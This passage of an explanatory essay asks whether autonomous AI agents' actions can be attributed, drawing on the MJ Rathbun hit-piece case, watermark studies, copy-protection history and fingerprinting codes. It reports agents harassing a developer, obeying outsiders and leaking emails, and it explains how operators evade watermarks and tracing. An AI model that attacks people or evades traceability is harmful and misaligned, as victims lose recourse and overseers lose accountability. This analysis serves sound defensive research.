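# Can the actions of autonomous AI agents be reliably attributed online?

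## What it means to attribute an agent's action

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can send messages, publish pages, buy things and execute code. Attribution means linking something an agent produced or did to its source. Depending on who is asking, the source may be the model, one run of the model, the account behind that run, or a person responsible for it. Researchers and companies have proposed many technical aids, including hidden marks in text, cryptographic signatures, proofs from computer chips and searches of company records. Each one's reliability depends on which source an investigator needs and who is trying to hide it.

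A case from February 2026 shows how hard it can be to decide whom to attribute an agent's action to. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, closed a proposed code change from a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun. The project wants a human involved in new contributions, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that this one was clearly AI-generated. The agent behind the account, called MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that it had published, attacking Shambaugh personally.

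*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of blog posts by the victim, Shambaugh, reconstructs the account's activity and finds an unbroken 59-hour stretch of work, with the attack appearing eight hours in. That is decent evidence that software was acting without a person at the keyboard, but it does not show whose software it was. The operator later came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment. Even after that statement, Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent had written the post without instruction or approval, a 20 percent chance that the operator had directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that there was no agent, only a human pretending to be one.

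### Four answers to the question "who did it?"

Attributing the post can mean identifying the model, the trained system that generated the words. That helps a developer who has to fix a fault but does little for a victim, because many customers use the same model. More narrowly, it can mean identifying the session, the single run of model calls that produced the post. It can also mean identifying the account under which the session ran at the vendor, the company that hosts the model. This account is separate from the agent's own GitHub account, which anyone could see. Finally, it can mean identifying the person or organisation legally responsible.

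Evidence that identifies one of these may not identify the next. If only the model is known, any of its concurrent sessions could have taken the action. The link from session to account is usually the most reliable, because vendors log the two together, but it exists only where there is a vendor. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists three common ways the link from account to person fails inside organisations: several people share the credentials an agent uses, an agent serves many people and nobody records which of them set a given task, or the identity system never tied the agent to an accountable owner. Mature standards for closing these gaps already exist, so the failures are more administrative than scientific.

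Deliberate concealment is harder to fix. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which examines a national identity layer for agents in China, calls for two links that investigators can verify independently, from action to agent and from agent to legal person. It concedes that this legal person may be a straw man, identifiable but not the party responsible. Chains of delegation cause a similar problem even when no one acts in bad faith. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), one agent hands a task to another, which uses a third party's add-on to fetch sensitive data. The log shows the second agent's request but not that the first agent started the task.

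In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Herbert Lin (2016) distinguishes three things that attributing a computer intrusion can mean: identifying the machine, the perpetrator or the party ultimately responsible. He gives the example of an invented attack on a US Defense Department computer. The traffic comes from an 84-year-old woman's machine in Arkansas, which a man in Greece has taken over. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group whose head is friends with a Russian intelligence officer. Forensics can find the Arkansas machine and perhaps the man's machine in Greece. Lin argues that deciding which government or gang to hold responsible is a legal and political judgment that technical evidence alone cannot settle.

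Agents complicate attribution further because their instructions may come from a stranger. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a small group of live agents. The agents carried out most requests from people other than their operators, and one gave an outsider a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. An investigator who correctly traced that disclosure to the operator's account would still be wrong to treat the operator as the culprit.

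Some purposes require only part of the chain. *Untangling Attribution*, a paper by Clark and Landau for a US workshop on deterring cyberattacks, points out that a site under a flood of traffic needs only the addresses of the attacking machines, but needs them immediately, while a prosecutor needs to identify a person and can wait. Similarly, a vendor can suspend the account running an agent without knowing who is behind it, but a court can do very little without that person's name.

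### What each party can see

The agents in the study by Shapira and colleagues ran on OpenClaw, the same open-source software that ran MJ Rathbun, and their set-up shows how an agent works. On every turn, the software combines several text files (a persona, operating instructions and notes about the user) with any new message or event and sends them to a model. The model returns text, which may include a command. The software executes the command and includes the result in the next call. By default, a timer also prompts the model every 30 minutes to check for anything that needs attention. The agents in the study seldom used such self-scheduling unless someone told them to. According to the account Shambaugh published, Rathbun's operator had told it to use self-scheduling for almost everything.

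This arrangement splits the evidence between victim and vendor, which *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls an observability gap. The victim sees the agent's action, such as a post, a phone call or network traffic. The vendor sees the model calls but not what the agent then did. The paper assumes that the vendor keeps the input, output, time, session and account of each call for a limited time. The operator sits between the two, controls the instructions, the tools and the machine, and can rewrite anything on its way to or from the model. Even a complete record of the harm therefore doesn't identify the vendor, and a vendor with a complete log has no reason to look at one session rather than another. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026, attribution came only once the two firms' separate investigations were connected.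 *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes linking the victim's evidence to the vendor's by planting distinctive content where the agent will read it and asking vendors to search their logs for it.

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* also reported that Rathbun's operator rotated between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

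People have always been able to act online without being identified, so anonymity is not unique to agents. Herbert Lin gives the example of someone opening a free email account from a coffee shop. Anonymity is also not always a defect. Clark and Landau rejected proposals to attach a personal identifier to every packet of internet data because sophisticated attackers, who work through other people's machines, would remain hard to trace. Ordinary users would lose privacy, including those who look up an illness on sites that deliberately avoid identifying them.

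Agents increase the volume of incidents to investigate. Chocron and colleagues accept that conventional investigation through platform records, payment trails and court orders is enough for individual incidents. But each incident requires a separate inquiry across several organisations, and one operator can run many agents at machine speed. Some harm will also be unintended, so the operator may not know there is anything to admit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* adds that existing governance is designed for human users and discrete transactions, and is poorly suited to software that persists and works across many systems. These are more convincing reasons for concern than Shambaugh's early claim that such agents offer "zero traceability", since he later found clues to his own attacker's location, which he chose not to publish.

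### Detection, and two ways of being wrong

Detecting that AI made something is different from attributing it. Shambaugh was sure from the start that a machine had written the attack, but this didn't help him identify the machine's owner. If a detector looks for one vendor's watermark, a signal hidden in the content, a positive result also points to that vendor. It normally doesn't identify the customer, because a mark shared by every customer's text can't be used to distinguish between them.

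Any such test can produce false negatives, where the agent's output passes as unmarked and the inquiry finds nobody, and false positives, where the test flags something innocent. Vendors usually present the false positive rate, the share of innocent items that the test flags, as a number they control.

That control is weaker than it looks. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten detectors for text and image watermarks, including those that Google and OpenAI have deployed, though it used its own reconstruction of OpenAI's. When the advertised error rate was 1 percent, the actual rate could exceed 40 percent. The worst cases were Google's SynthID on Python code and Stable Signature, an image scheme, on screenshots of web pages.

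A watermark depends on a secret key, and many schemes guarantee only that the false positive rate averages 1 percent over all the keys a vendor might have drawn. The vendor draws one key and uses it for everything. If 90 percent of keys never flag human writing and the other 10 percent flag a tenth of it, the average is 1 percent, but a vendor with a key from the second group wrongly flags one human text in ten. Other schemes set their threshold by running the test on a sample of unmarked content, which works only while later content resembles the sample. For SynthID, Python code did not resemble the sample, and every key the researchers tried failed on it.

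For schemes whose guarantee does hold on average, Dao and colleagues propose requiring much stronger evidence. If the average rate over keys is at most t, then at most a share δ of keys can have a rate above t/δ. A vendor that wants an overall rate of 1 percent can allow 0.5 percent for drawing a bad key and 0.5 percent for errors under a good one. The threshold then becomes 0.5 percent of 0.5 percent, or 0.0025 percent, which is 400 times stricter than 1 percent. For most schemes, this adds only a few misses. It does not work for the SynthID detector, which has no such average guarantee.

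Small error rates matter more in attribution than in detection, because attribution often means searching many sessions for one. If a vendor checked 100,000 sessions, a test that wrongly flags 1 percent of them would return about 1,000 unrelated sessions along with the one the vendor was looking for.

Attribution can fail by finding nobody or by blaming an innocent party. Finding nobody leaves the victim no worse off, and the inquiry can continue. A false accusation creates a second victim and may well end the search for the real culprit. A method can be excellent at avoiding one of these errors and poor at avoiding the other, so a single accuracy figure is not very informative.

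### Robustness, unforgeability and signatures

Error rates on ordinary content are measured on the assumption that nobody is interfering. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) defines two further properties that matter when someone is. Both concern an attacker who can collect as many marked outputs as they like. A watermark is robust if the attacker cannot make the check fail by lightly editing one of those outputs, which guards against misses. It is unforgeable if the attacker cannot produce content that passes the check but differs greatly from every output they collected, which guards against planted evidence. Most earlier work offered only a weaker protection against false positives, which covers people who have never seen the key or any marked text. This protects a novelist whose own writing might be flagged by accident, but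 not a company that someone is trying to frame.

Neither property is absolute. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) stresses that robustness holds only against a class of changes fixed in advance, such as compression, noise or scaling. The two properties also conflict, because a mark that survives small edits will also survive small malicious ones, such as inserting the word "not". Lin and colleagues admit that no single measure of closeness is likely to match every judgment about who is to blame. Their scheme therefore also recovers the original wording, so that an investigator can compare it with the edited text.

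A digital signature, by contrast, is very hard to forge but very easy to lose, since it normally travels beside the message and anyone can leave it off. The signer holds two mathematically linked keys, a secret key and a public key that anyone may have. Software computes the signature from the message and the secret key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, and nobody can feasibly produce a matching signature without the secret key. If a single character of the message changes, the check fails. A valid signature shows only that the holder of the key signed the message, not who the holder is. Shambaugh's test for people claiming to own the Rathbun agent had the same limit, though it used no cryptography. He asked each claimant to send him a unique code and then post it from one of the agent's accounts, which would show control of the account but leave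 the claimant anonymous. Watermarks use keys too, and if a vendor publishes the checking key instead of keeping it secret, anyone can run the check, including forgers.

### Four adversaries

Whether a method works depends on what the other side can do, and four cases cover most of the ground.

Actions are easiest to attribute when the operator does not hide. Chocron and colleagues describe a customer-retention agent that learns that guilt-laden messages reduce cancellations and escalates to harassment, and a price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's servers. The operators meant no harm and have not removed any marks or identifiers, but the victims still cannot tell who the operators are.

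A more determined operator still rents a hosted model but puts the content that passes through it into another form, for example by paraphrasing the model's output before publishing it or rewriting incoming material before the model reads it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, an international review of AI safeguards, found that relatively simple processing can remove, forge or degrade the signals that trace AI-generated content. This operator cannot alter the vendor's log of the calls. Rathbun's operator fits neither description neatly, because they apparently rewrote nothing but deliberately spread the calls over several vendors.

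A forger wants their action to be attributed to someone else. They might put a vendor's watermark on harmful text that the vendor's model didn't write, or act through credentials stolen from another customer. Making a watermark harder to remove doesn't stop them, and a watermark becomes more useful to them as the public trusts it more.

The last adversary has a copy of the model itself. As Bengio and colleagues note, anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and run and alter it without the developer's oversight. No vendor sees the calls, so no vendor has a log to search or an account to suspend. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from the scope of their method. If the developer built a mark into the model or its software, this operator has the whole mechanism on their own machine and can take as long as they like to study and remove it.

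## What happened when copy protection was placed in opponents' hands

An operator who runs a downloaded model has any mark its developer built into it, much like someone who bought a copy-protected game or film in the 1990s had the copy protection. Software, television, film and music companies spent about three decades giving protective mechanisms to customers, some of whom wanted to defeat them. Their experience is probably the best evidence available on how well such mechanisms hold up.

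Copy protection has to work against the recipient, whereas encryption normally lets two cooperating people keep an outsider out. Under digital rights management (DRM), a seller encrypts a song or film and then supplies a key, with conditions such as how many times the customer may play it. The player needs the key to play the file, and the seller relies on the player to enforce the conditions, even though the customer owns it. The security engineer Ross Anderson notes in *Copyright and DRM* (2020) that the seller saw the PC's owner as the enemy. Computer companies told the music industry that DRM was intrinsically impossible on a general-purpose computer, but they built it anyway because the music and film companies controlled the content people wanted to play and had more influence in Congress.

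### Software protection

Early microcomputers had no serial numbers, so a program couldn't tell one machine from another. In 1976 Bill Gates complained that fewer than 10 percent of microcomputer users had paid Microsoft for its BASIC. Vendors responded by tying each copy to something hard to duplicate, such as a plug-in device called a dongle, a specially made disk, or the particular mix of components in the buyer's PC.

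In most of these products, the program itself ran the check on the buyer's computer. Hobbyists removed the checks for fun and raced to publish unprotected versions after each launch. Even paying customers often used these versions, because they were easier to back up and often more reliable. The products that resisted this kept some essential code out of the buyer's reach, either inside a dongle that did part of the computation or on a separate server.

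By the late 1980s, vendors had mostly stopped using technical means to protect mass-market programs, partly because people kept defeating them. Other reasons, according to the 2008 edition of Anderson's chapter, were that dongles interfered with each other, that protection caused trouble when customers restored backups, and that people who liked a pirated tool often bought it later. The industry turned to the law instead, prosecuting large companies that tolerated unlicensed copies and sending threatening letters to smaller ones.

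Some crude measures worked better than their technical strength would suggest. In 1981 Anderson worked for a firm whose stock-control program displayed a fault number every few months and asked the customer to phone for help. The number was the customer's encrypted licence number, and the firm gave out a password only if the caller's identity matched it. Any customer who understood this could have defeated it easily, but the person who saw the message was usually a junior clerk, who phoned the firm as asked.

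### Pay-TV smartcards

Pay-TV operators had an advantage over software vendors because they were in continuous contact with their customers' equipment and could change the keys. In the late 1980s and 1990s, they scrambled their broadcasts and gave each subscriber a smartcard. The card held the long-term secrets and used them to supply the set-top box with short-lived keys for whatever the subscriber had paid to watch. Operators put the secrets in the card because it was much cheaper to replace than the set-top box if someone broke the security.

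Commercial pirates extracted the secrets and sold cloned cards, usually within months of each new issue. Operators didn't want to replace cards more than once a year, since each cost several dollars and a subscription usually brought in less than $20 a month. By the middle of 1995 Sky, the main satellite broadcaster in the UK, was losing 5 percent of its revenue to pirate cards. Most of these cards came by mail order from Dublin, because the industry had lost a lawsuit against an Irish pirate and needed years to get European law changed. One operator lost its master keys without anyone attacking a card, when the buyer of a second-hand PC found them on its hard disk.

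Between card issues, the operators bought pirate cards, looked for small differences from the genuine ones, and broadcast instructions that made only the clones fail. One cable station identified pirate viewers by advertising a free T-shirt with a phone number that did not appear on legitimate subscribers' screens.

### Cutting off one card among ten million

When one subscriber's key turns up in pirate cards, the operator has to give a new master key to every other subscriber. The broadcasts had room for about ten control messages a second, so sending a separate message to each of ten million subscribers would take more than eleven days. The pay-TV system Eurocrypt avoided this by arranging its keys in a tree.

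The principle is easiest to see with eight cards. All eight hold the master key. Cards 1 to 4 share a group key, and cards 5 to 8 share another. Within each group, each pair of cards shares a further key, and every card also has a key of its own. If the secrets of card 2 leak, the pirates have four keys: the master key, the key for cards 1 to 4, the key for cards 1 and 2, and card 2's own key. The operator makes new versions of the three shared keys and broadcasts five messages:

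| Message | Contents | Key needed to open it | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New master key | Key for cards 5 to 8 | Cards 5 to 8 |
| 2 | New master key | New key for cards 1 to 4 | Cards 1, 3 and 4 |
| 3 | New key for cards 1 to 4 | Key for cards 3 and 4 | Cards 3 and 4 |
| 4 | New key for cards 1 to 4 | New key for cards 1 and 2 | Card 1 |
| 5 | New key for cards 1 and 2 | Card 1's own key | Card 1 |

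Half the audience gets the new master key from the first message alone. Card 1 has the longest route to it, through messages 5, 4 and 2. Card 2 has none of the keys needed to read the messages.

Doubling the audience adds one level to the tree and two messages to the broadcast. With L levels below the master key, the operator needs 2L − 1 messages. Ten million subscribers require 24 levels, since 23 levels cover about 8.4 million subscribers and 24 cover about 16.8 million. The operator therefore needs 47 messages, consistent with Anderson's figure of fewer than fifty, and they take about five seconds to send.

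The tree was useful only once the operator knew which key to revoke. To find out, the operator might have to break into a pirate card, and a card containing several subscribers' keys would keep working until the operator had found and revoked them all. The tree was also no help against a subscriber who passed on the short-lived descrambling keys but kept the card's own secrets private. Every card produced the same short-lived keys for a given programme, so the operator could not tell from a leaked key who had leaked it.

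### DVDs

The film industry could do much less to recover if its copy protection was broken, because nobody can re-encrypt a disc that a customer already has. Hollywood refused to release first-class films on DVD without copy protection, and the electronics companies added a scrambling system, CSS, at the last minute. US export rules limited its key to 40 bits, or about a trillion possible keys, but the design was so poor that the effective length was 16 bits, or 65,536 keys.

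Every licensed DVD player contained the descrambling mechanism. *Memorandum Order, in MPAA v. Reimerdes, Corley and Kazan* (2000), a US court ruling, recorded that the industry had licensed CSS to hundreds of manufacturers and distributors and had sold more than 5 million players. The protection lasted from the US launch in 1996 until October 1999, when a descrambling program called DeCSS appeared on the internet. Specialists had known at launch that the system was weak, so those three years do not measure its strength. In the meantime, home computers and networks had become able to handle files as large as films, and users of the free operating system Linux had gained a reason to break the system because they had no licensed way to play DVDs.

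The studios sued, and a US appeals court upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from publishing the DeCSS code, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Hollywood Studios Win Court Ruling in DVD Copyright Case* (2001). By then the code had spread to foreign websites, T-shirts and songs. Norway prosecuted Jon Lech Johansen, the teenager who wrote DeCSS, and lost on appeal in 2003. The break did not ruin the studios' business, and by 2008 Disney was making most of its money from DVD sales.

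An earlier test had made this kind of protection look stronger than it was. Intel paid Anderson's group at Cambridge to spend two weeks attacking a prototype DVD player program whose code Intel had deliberately obscured. The group got about halfway, and Intel told customers that Cambridge could not break it. Johansen later spent a month on the code and broke it. Anderson concludes that surviving two weeks of testing does not guarantee protection against someone who tries for longer. The same applies to any mark that an opponent can examine at home.

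### The SDMI challenge

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of record and technology companies, planned to hide a watermark in recordings, a signal indicating whether a player could copy or accept the track. The watermark would have to be inaudible and hard to remove, and every compliant player would need to contain a detector for it.

SDMI invited the public to attack four candidate watermarks between 15 September and 8 October 2000. *Reading Between the Lines* (2001), by Craver, McGregor and colleagues, says that for each watermark, entrants received a song with and without the mark, a second song with the mark only, and access to a website that judged attempts to remove it. Entrants had no documentation and no copy of the detector. Craver, McGregor and their colleagues, mostly from Princeton and Rice universities, produced files that the website accepted for all four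 watermarks.

The sound quality of the altered music remained in dispute. Files from the attack on one watermark passed SDMI's later test with expert listeners, and the team was confident it could improve its other attacks with more material. The website's verdicts helped the attackers, but a pirate with a real player would have had at least as much help and no three-week deadline.

According to EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions about Felten & USENIX v. RIAA Legal Case* (2001), the record industry's trade body threatened to sue the researchers when they tried to publish their paper, and they withdrew it from a conference in April 2001. EFF, a digital-rights group, represented the researchers. EFF (2002) reported that after they went to court, the industry promised not to sue over a presentation in August 2001.

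By then SDMI had suspended its search for a watermark. In May 2001 the trade magazine TWICE quoted SDMI's statement that there was "no consensus" for any combination of the proposed technologies. The successful attack was probably one of several causes. According to the fuller statement in The Register's *Dead in the watermark, SDMI turns to chips, players* (2001), members had also weighed sound quality and efficiency, and one member told TWICE that record companies had already adopted other systems. SDMI was to discuss its future in September, but it postponed the meeting without setting a new date, according to TWICE's *SDMI Indefinitely Postpones A Reevaluation Of Its Future* (2001).

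### Which uses of a watermark fail first

Edward Felten, who led the team that attacked the SDMI marks, later drew general lessons from that work and from a similar analysis of a CD protection system. *How Watermarks Fail*, his 2006 post on the blog Freedom to Tinker, identifies three things that help an opponent. The first is having the same file with and without the mark, since comparing the two reveals where the mark is. The second is having several copies of a file with different marks, which is almost as useful for the same reason. The third is having a device that detects the mark. An opponent can learn a great deal from the device without opening it, by using it to check whether an attempt at removal has worked. Felten ranks four uses of watermarks by how much of this help they give an opponent.

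| Felten's ranking | How the publisher uses the mark | What the opponent has to work with |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | One version of each file, with a secret mark that no public device can read | No second version to compare and no detector |
| Much weaker | One mark per file, which consumer devices check for | A detector to study or to test attempts on |
| Weaker still | A different mark for each customer | Other customers' copies for comparison |
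| Weakest | A different mark for each customer, with public instructions for reading it | Other customers' copies, and full knowledge of the detector |

Felten's example of a good use of watermarking is a publisher that puts the same mark in everything it releases and then searches broadcasts and downloads for it. Copy protection can't use this arrangement, which is the strongest, because it needs either a detector in every player or a different mark for every customer.

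The ranking is awkward for attribution because a mark shared by all of a vendor's customers can't identify one of them, while giving each customer a different mark lets them compare copies. Felten accepts that a cleverly constructed mark could in theory survive comparison of a limited number of copies, but says the theory's assumptions seldom hold in practice.

His reasoning doesn't fully apply to language models because it assumes that thousands of people hold the same song. A model normally writes new text for each request, so two customers will rarely have the same passage with different marks. The danger from detectors applies more directly. Anderson, surveying the field fourteen years after Felten, still thought it difficult to design a mark that survives once the opponent knows how the detector works.

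### Why one successful extraction was enough

Most people who watched pirated films had never broken any protection. Four Microsoft engineers set out the reason in a paper on what they called the darknet, meaning all the channels through which people pass on copies, from file-sharing networks to discs exchanged by friends. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), start from three assumptions:

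1. Some fraction of users will be able to get any widely distributed item in a form that permits copying.
2. Users will copy items when they can and when the items interest them.
3. Fast connections link the users to each other.

If all three hold, only one person needs to obtain an unprotected copy. That person might be an expert who defeats the protection, or someone who gets the item before it is protected. Everyone else then receives an ordinary copy and needs no skill to use it.

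The paper distinguishes this from a leak of the method. If someone defeats one player, at least everything that player can open can be copied. If the same technique works on every other player of its kind, the design also suffers from what the paper calls "break once, break everywhere". Its leading example is CSS, because DeCSS worked for anybody who downloaded it. A better design can prevent one break from spreading to other players, but it can't retrieve films that have already leaked.

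How well copy protection works then depends on the third assumption. Biddle and colleagues argued that even sophisticated protection would be useless if copies could reach everyone instantly, while even weak protection would be highly effective if people shared only within small, isolated groups. The law could push sharing some way towards isolated groups. Courts had effectively shut down Napster, which relied on a central index they could target. On its successor, Gnutella, a tiny fraction of users supplied most of the files and could be traced. Biddle and colleagues still expected overlapping circles of friends to spread popular items almost as well as a global network.

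They also limited the argument to goods sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people, and left out military and industrial secrets. They advised sellers of such goods to compete on convenience and price, because a locked song is less useful than a pirated one and stronger protection may drive customers away.

### What held

Industry eventually took something close to that advice. Music and film moved to subscription streaming, and since the early 2010s most software has moved towards subscriptions in which some or all of the program runs on the vendor's computers. For software this removes the original difficulty, because the customer receives the program's results but never the whole program. Similarly, much of an online game's logic runs on a server, so the company can give away the part that runs on the player's machine, though cheating remains a problem.

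Film is a less clear success. Streaming services still send the film to the viewer's device, and as of 2020 they still used DRM in the browser to make copying harder. Streaming did make subscriptions straightforward to manage. It also gave companies a record of what each customer watches or listens to, which courts can demand. Anderson regards those records as a privacy problem, but they are also the kind of evidence attribution needs.

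Where secrets had to stay in customers' hands, fast replacement helped. The pay-TV industry learned to plan for breaks and to build products with unused features that it could activate later. Microsoft kept moving the code that guarded its media keys to different parts of Windows. Anderson thinks such methods can work moderately well if the maintainers are capable and motivated, but adds that very often they aren't. Pay-TV cards became much harder to forge once manufacturers built secret encryption methods into the chip, which left only a handful of laboratories able to attack them. The industry hired or sponsored many of those laboratories and watched the rest.

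Prosecution worked best against people who sold pirated goods, because a business has premises, suppliers and customers. The British pirate Chris Cary paid a Canadian company $105,000 to analyse Sky's card and sold forged cards through an Irish front company. Sky placed a spy in the Dublin sales office, and the spy copied documents showing that Cary was running the business from the UK. When the British authorities declined to act, Sky prosecuted him privately and won. He absconded from an open prison, and Sky's detectives tracked him down in New Zealand.

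When customers registered their copies of Office online, the serial numbers showed Microsoft that a third of the copies sold in Germany were counterfeit. Microsoft traced the counterfeits to a small factory near Cambridge. Almost all the staff there believed they were working for a legitimate supplier, so finding the factory did not by itself identify the people responsible.

Measures aimed only at casual copying also lasted. Many business programs displayed the registered owner's name on the screen, which discouraged honest users from giving copies to colleagues, though it didn't stop pirates who registered under a false name. Biddle and colleagues similarly thought that sellers to corporations had less to fear, since corporations mostly try to stay within the law.

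### How far the comparison with AI goes

A hosted model is like software that runs on the vendor's server, because the customer gets only the outputs. The history of copy protection is fairly encouraging for attributing the actions of agents that use hosted models, provided someone knows which vendor's log to search.

A mark in the outputs is less secure evidence, but it has an easier task than a copy-protection mark had. Copy protection was meant to stop people from using something, so it failed if even one user in a thousand could defeat it, because the other 999 could get their copies from that one. If one operator in a thousand removes a mark used for attribution, it still identifies the rest, although the one who removes it is likely to be the one investigators most want to find.

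Biddle and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 2002. They dismissed schemes in which media players check for a watermark and block playback, but saw fewer technical problems in marking each buyer's copy and tracing it after a leak. The publisher can keep the detector and its keys private, so someone who tries to remove the mark can't be sure it worked. They were still unsure whether such evidence would stand up in court, given the risk of false positives.

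A secret mark may also stop being useful once it is produced as evidence. Anderson notes that proving in court whether a copy was licensed can mean disclosing the mark and its key, so a publisher may need several marks. Tracing marks can depend on secrecy too. From the 1980s, colour copiers sold in the United States printed a barely visible pattern of yellow dots to help catch currency forgers. A Dutch court case revealed the practice in 2004, volunteers worked out the code, and software to remove the dots is now available.

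Other differences make attribution harder. Cary needed customers, and they led investigators to him. Someone who uses an agent to harass a stranger sells nothing, so investigators have no customers or supply chain to trace. Low prices and convenience won back many people who only wanted cheap music, but they offer little to someone who wants to avoid being identified.

The darknet argument is strongest for open-weight models. If a developer builds a mark into a model and publishes it, one capable person can remove the mark and publish the result. Later users need no skill and may not know there was a mark. Unlike a leaked song, an unmarked model can keep producing new text and actions for everyone who uses it. The security specialists Gleichauf and Geer add in *Digital Watermarks Are Not Ready for Large Language Models* (2024) that nobody can force open-weight models into a marking scheme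 in the first place.

Replacing keys quickly rescued pay-TV because pirate cards still depended on the operator's broadcasts and stopped working when the keys changed. It would not stop someone from running an unmarked model on their own computer, because the model needs nothing further from its developer.

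## Codes that give each account its own mark

A developer that publishes a model gives everyone the same file, so any mark in it is the same for everyone. A vendor that hosts its model can instead mark each account's outputs differently, so that a marked text or image points to one account. The film industry has long done something similar. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) describes how distributors put a different watermark in each review copy, and how watermarks in cinemas can reveal the theatre, and even the seat and time, of an illegal recording.

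Tracing codes, which most of the literature calls fingerprinting codes, are meant to withstand the comparison of copies that Felten warned about. Each recipient gets a different mark, and the marks are designed so that if several recipients pool their copies, at least one of them can still be identified.

### What pooled copies reveal

Suppose a distributor prepares two versions, A and B, of each of six scenes. Viewers can't tell the versions apart, and each of three reviewers gets a different combination.

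| Copy | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 | Scene 4 | Scene 5 | Scene 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | A | B | A | A | B | B |
| Reviewer 2 | A | A | B | A | B | B |
| Reviewer 3 | A | A | A | B | B | A |
| Leaked copy | A | A | A | A | B | B |

If Reviewers 1 and 2 compare copies, they find differences in scenes 2 and 3 and can use either version of each. Their copies match everywhere else, so they don't learn that the other scenes are marked too. Adding Reviewer 3's copy reveals the marks in scenes 4 and 6, but not those in scenes 1 and 5.

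Dan Boneh and James Shaw, who designed the first reasonably practical tracing codes in the 1990s, turned this observation into the marking assumption, which is that colluders can change a mark only where their copies differ. If all their copies have version A of a scene, the leaked copy has version A too.

Even under this assumption, the distributor can't be certain whom to accuse. At each position, the leaked copy in the table uses the version that most of the reviewers received. It matches nobody's copy, but any two of the three reviewers could have assembled it, so each reviewer could be innocent. A longer code would not help, because colluders can use the majority version at every position, however many positions there are.

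Boneh and Shaw therefore allowed a small probability of error. The distributor chooses the largest number of colluders the code must handle. If no more than that number pool their copies, then, except with that small probability, the distributor identifies at least one of them and accuses no innocent person. No code can guarantee identifying more than one. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) points out that the group can always leak one member's copy unedited, which contains no trace of the others.

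### Why the length grows with the square of the colluders

The length of Boneh and Shaw's codes grew with the fourth power of the number of colluders, according to *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019). In *Optimal probabilistic fingerprint codes* (2003), Gábor Tardos reduced this growth to the square of that number and proved that no code's length could grow more slowly.

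Tardos's method gives every recipient a score. For each position, the distributor secretly draws a probability p and gives each recipient version B with that probability, and version A otherwise. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2011) analyses a later form of the scoring rule. Suppose p is 0.1 at some position and the leaked copy has version B there. Under this rule, a recipient who had B gains √((1 − p)/p) = 3 points, and one who had A loses √(p/(1 − p)) = ⅓ of a point. If the leaked copy has version A, the signs are reversed. A match with the leaked copy is therefore stronger evidence against a recipient when the shared version is rarer.

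An innocent recipient's versions are unrelated to the leaked copy, so the recipient's expected score at each position is zero. A 10 percent chance of gaining 3 points balances a 90 percent chance of losing ⅓. Over a code of length ℓ, an innocent score typically drifts from zero by about √ℓ. The colluders' combined score grows in proportion to ℓ, because the leaked version at every position came from one of them, and each of the c colluders gets a share of roughly ℓ/c. For a colluder to stand out from innocent recipients, ℓ/c must be well above √ℓ, so ℓ must be well above c².

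How far above depends on the number of recipients, n, and on ε, the acceptable chance of accusing anyone innocent. The full formula is

ℓ = d × c² × ln(n/ε),

where d is a constant that depends on the scheme and on how tightly mathematicians can analyse it.

### A worked example

If a vendor with a million accounts wants to withstand five colluders and accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of accusing anyone innocent, then c² is 25, n/ε is a billion, and ln(n/ε) is about 20.7. Tardos originally used a constant of 100 and rounded the logarithm up, here to 21. Laarhoven and de Weger later proved that much smaller constants are enough.

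| Constant | Proven limit on the chance of catching no colluder | Positions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Tardos) | About 1 in 100,000 | 52,500 |
| 23.79 (Laarhoven and de Weger) | 1 in a billion | About 12,300 |
| 10.89 (Laarhoven and de Weger) | 1 in 2 | About 5,600 |

There is little room for further improvement. *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (2013) reports that for large groups of colluders no scheme can have a constant below 2. Even if that limit applied to a group of five, the code would need about 1,000 positions.

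Most published image watermarks carry far fewer bits than the 12,300-position code needs. The 64-bit marks in the first large study of attribution to individual users would hold about half a percent of it, and a 1,024-bit mark, among the largest that researchers have tested, would hold about a twelfth. For film, *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* puts the reliable capacity of a typical system at about seven bits per minute, or 840 bits in two hours. That is just short of the roughly 900 positions needed for two colluders among a million recipients, even at the most lenient constant in the table.

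The code has to be this long almost entirely because of collusion. If nobody colluded and nothing damaged the mark, 20 bits would be enough to give each of a million accounts its own number. Doubling the number of colluders quadruples the code's length, while having ten times as many accounts lengthens it by only 11 percent.

Laarhoven and de Weger note that someone who holds several differently marked copies counts as several users. An operator who opens ten accounts therefore counts as ten colluders. A code to resist them would require about 49,300 positions at the 23.79 constant, and a code designed for five colluders guarantees nothing against that operator. Limiting how many accounts one person can open may improve attribution more than a better code would.

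### Marking generated images by account

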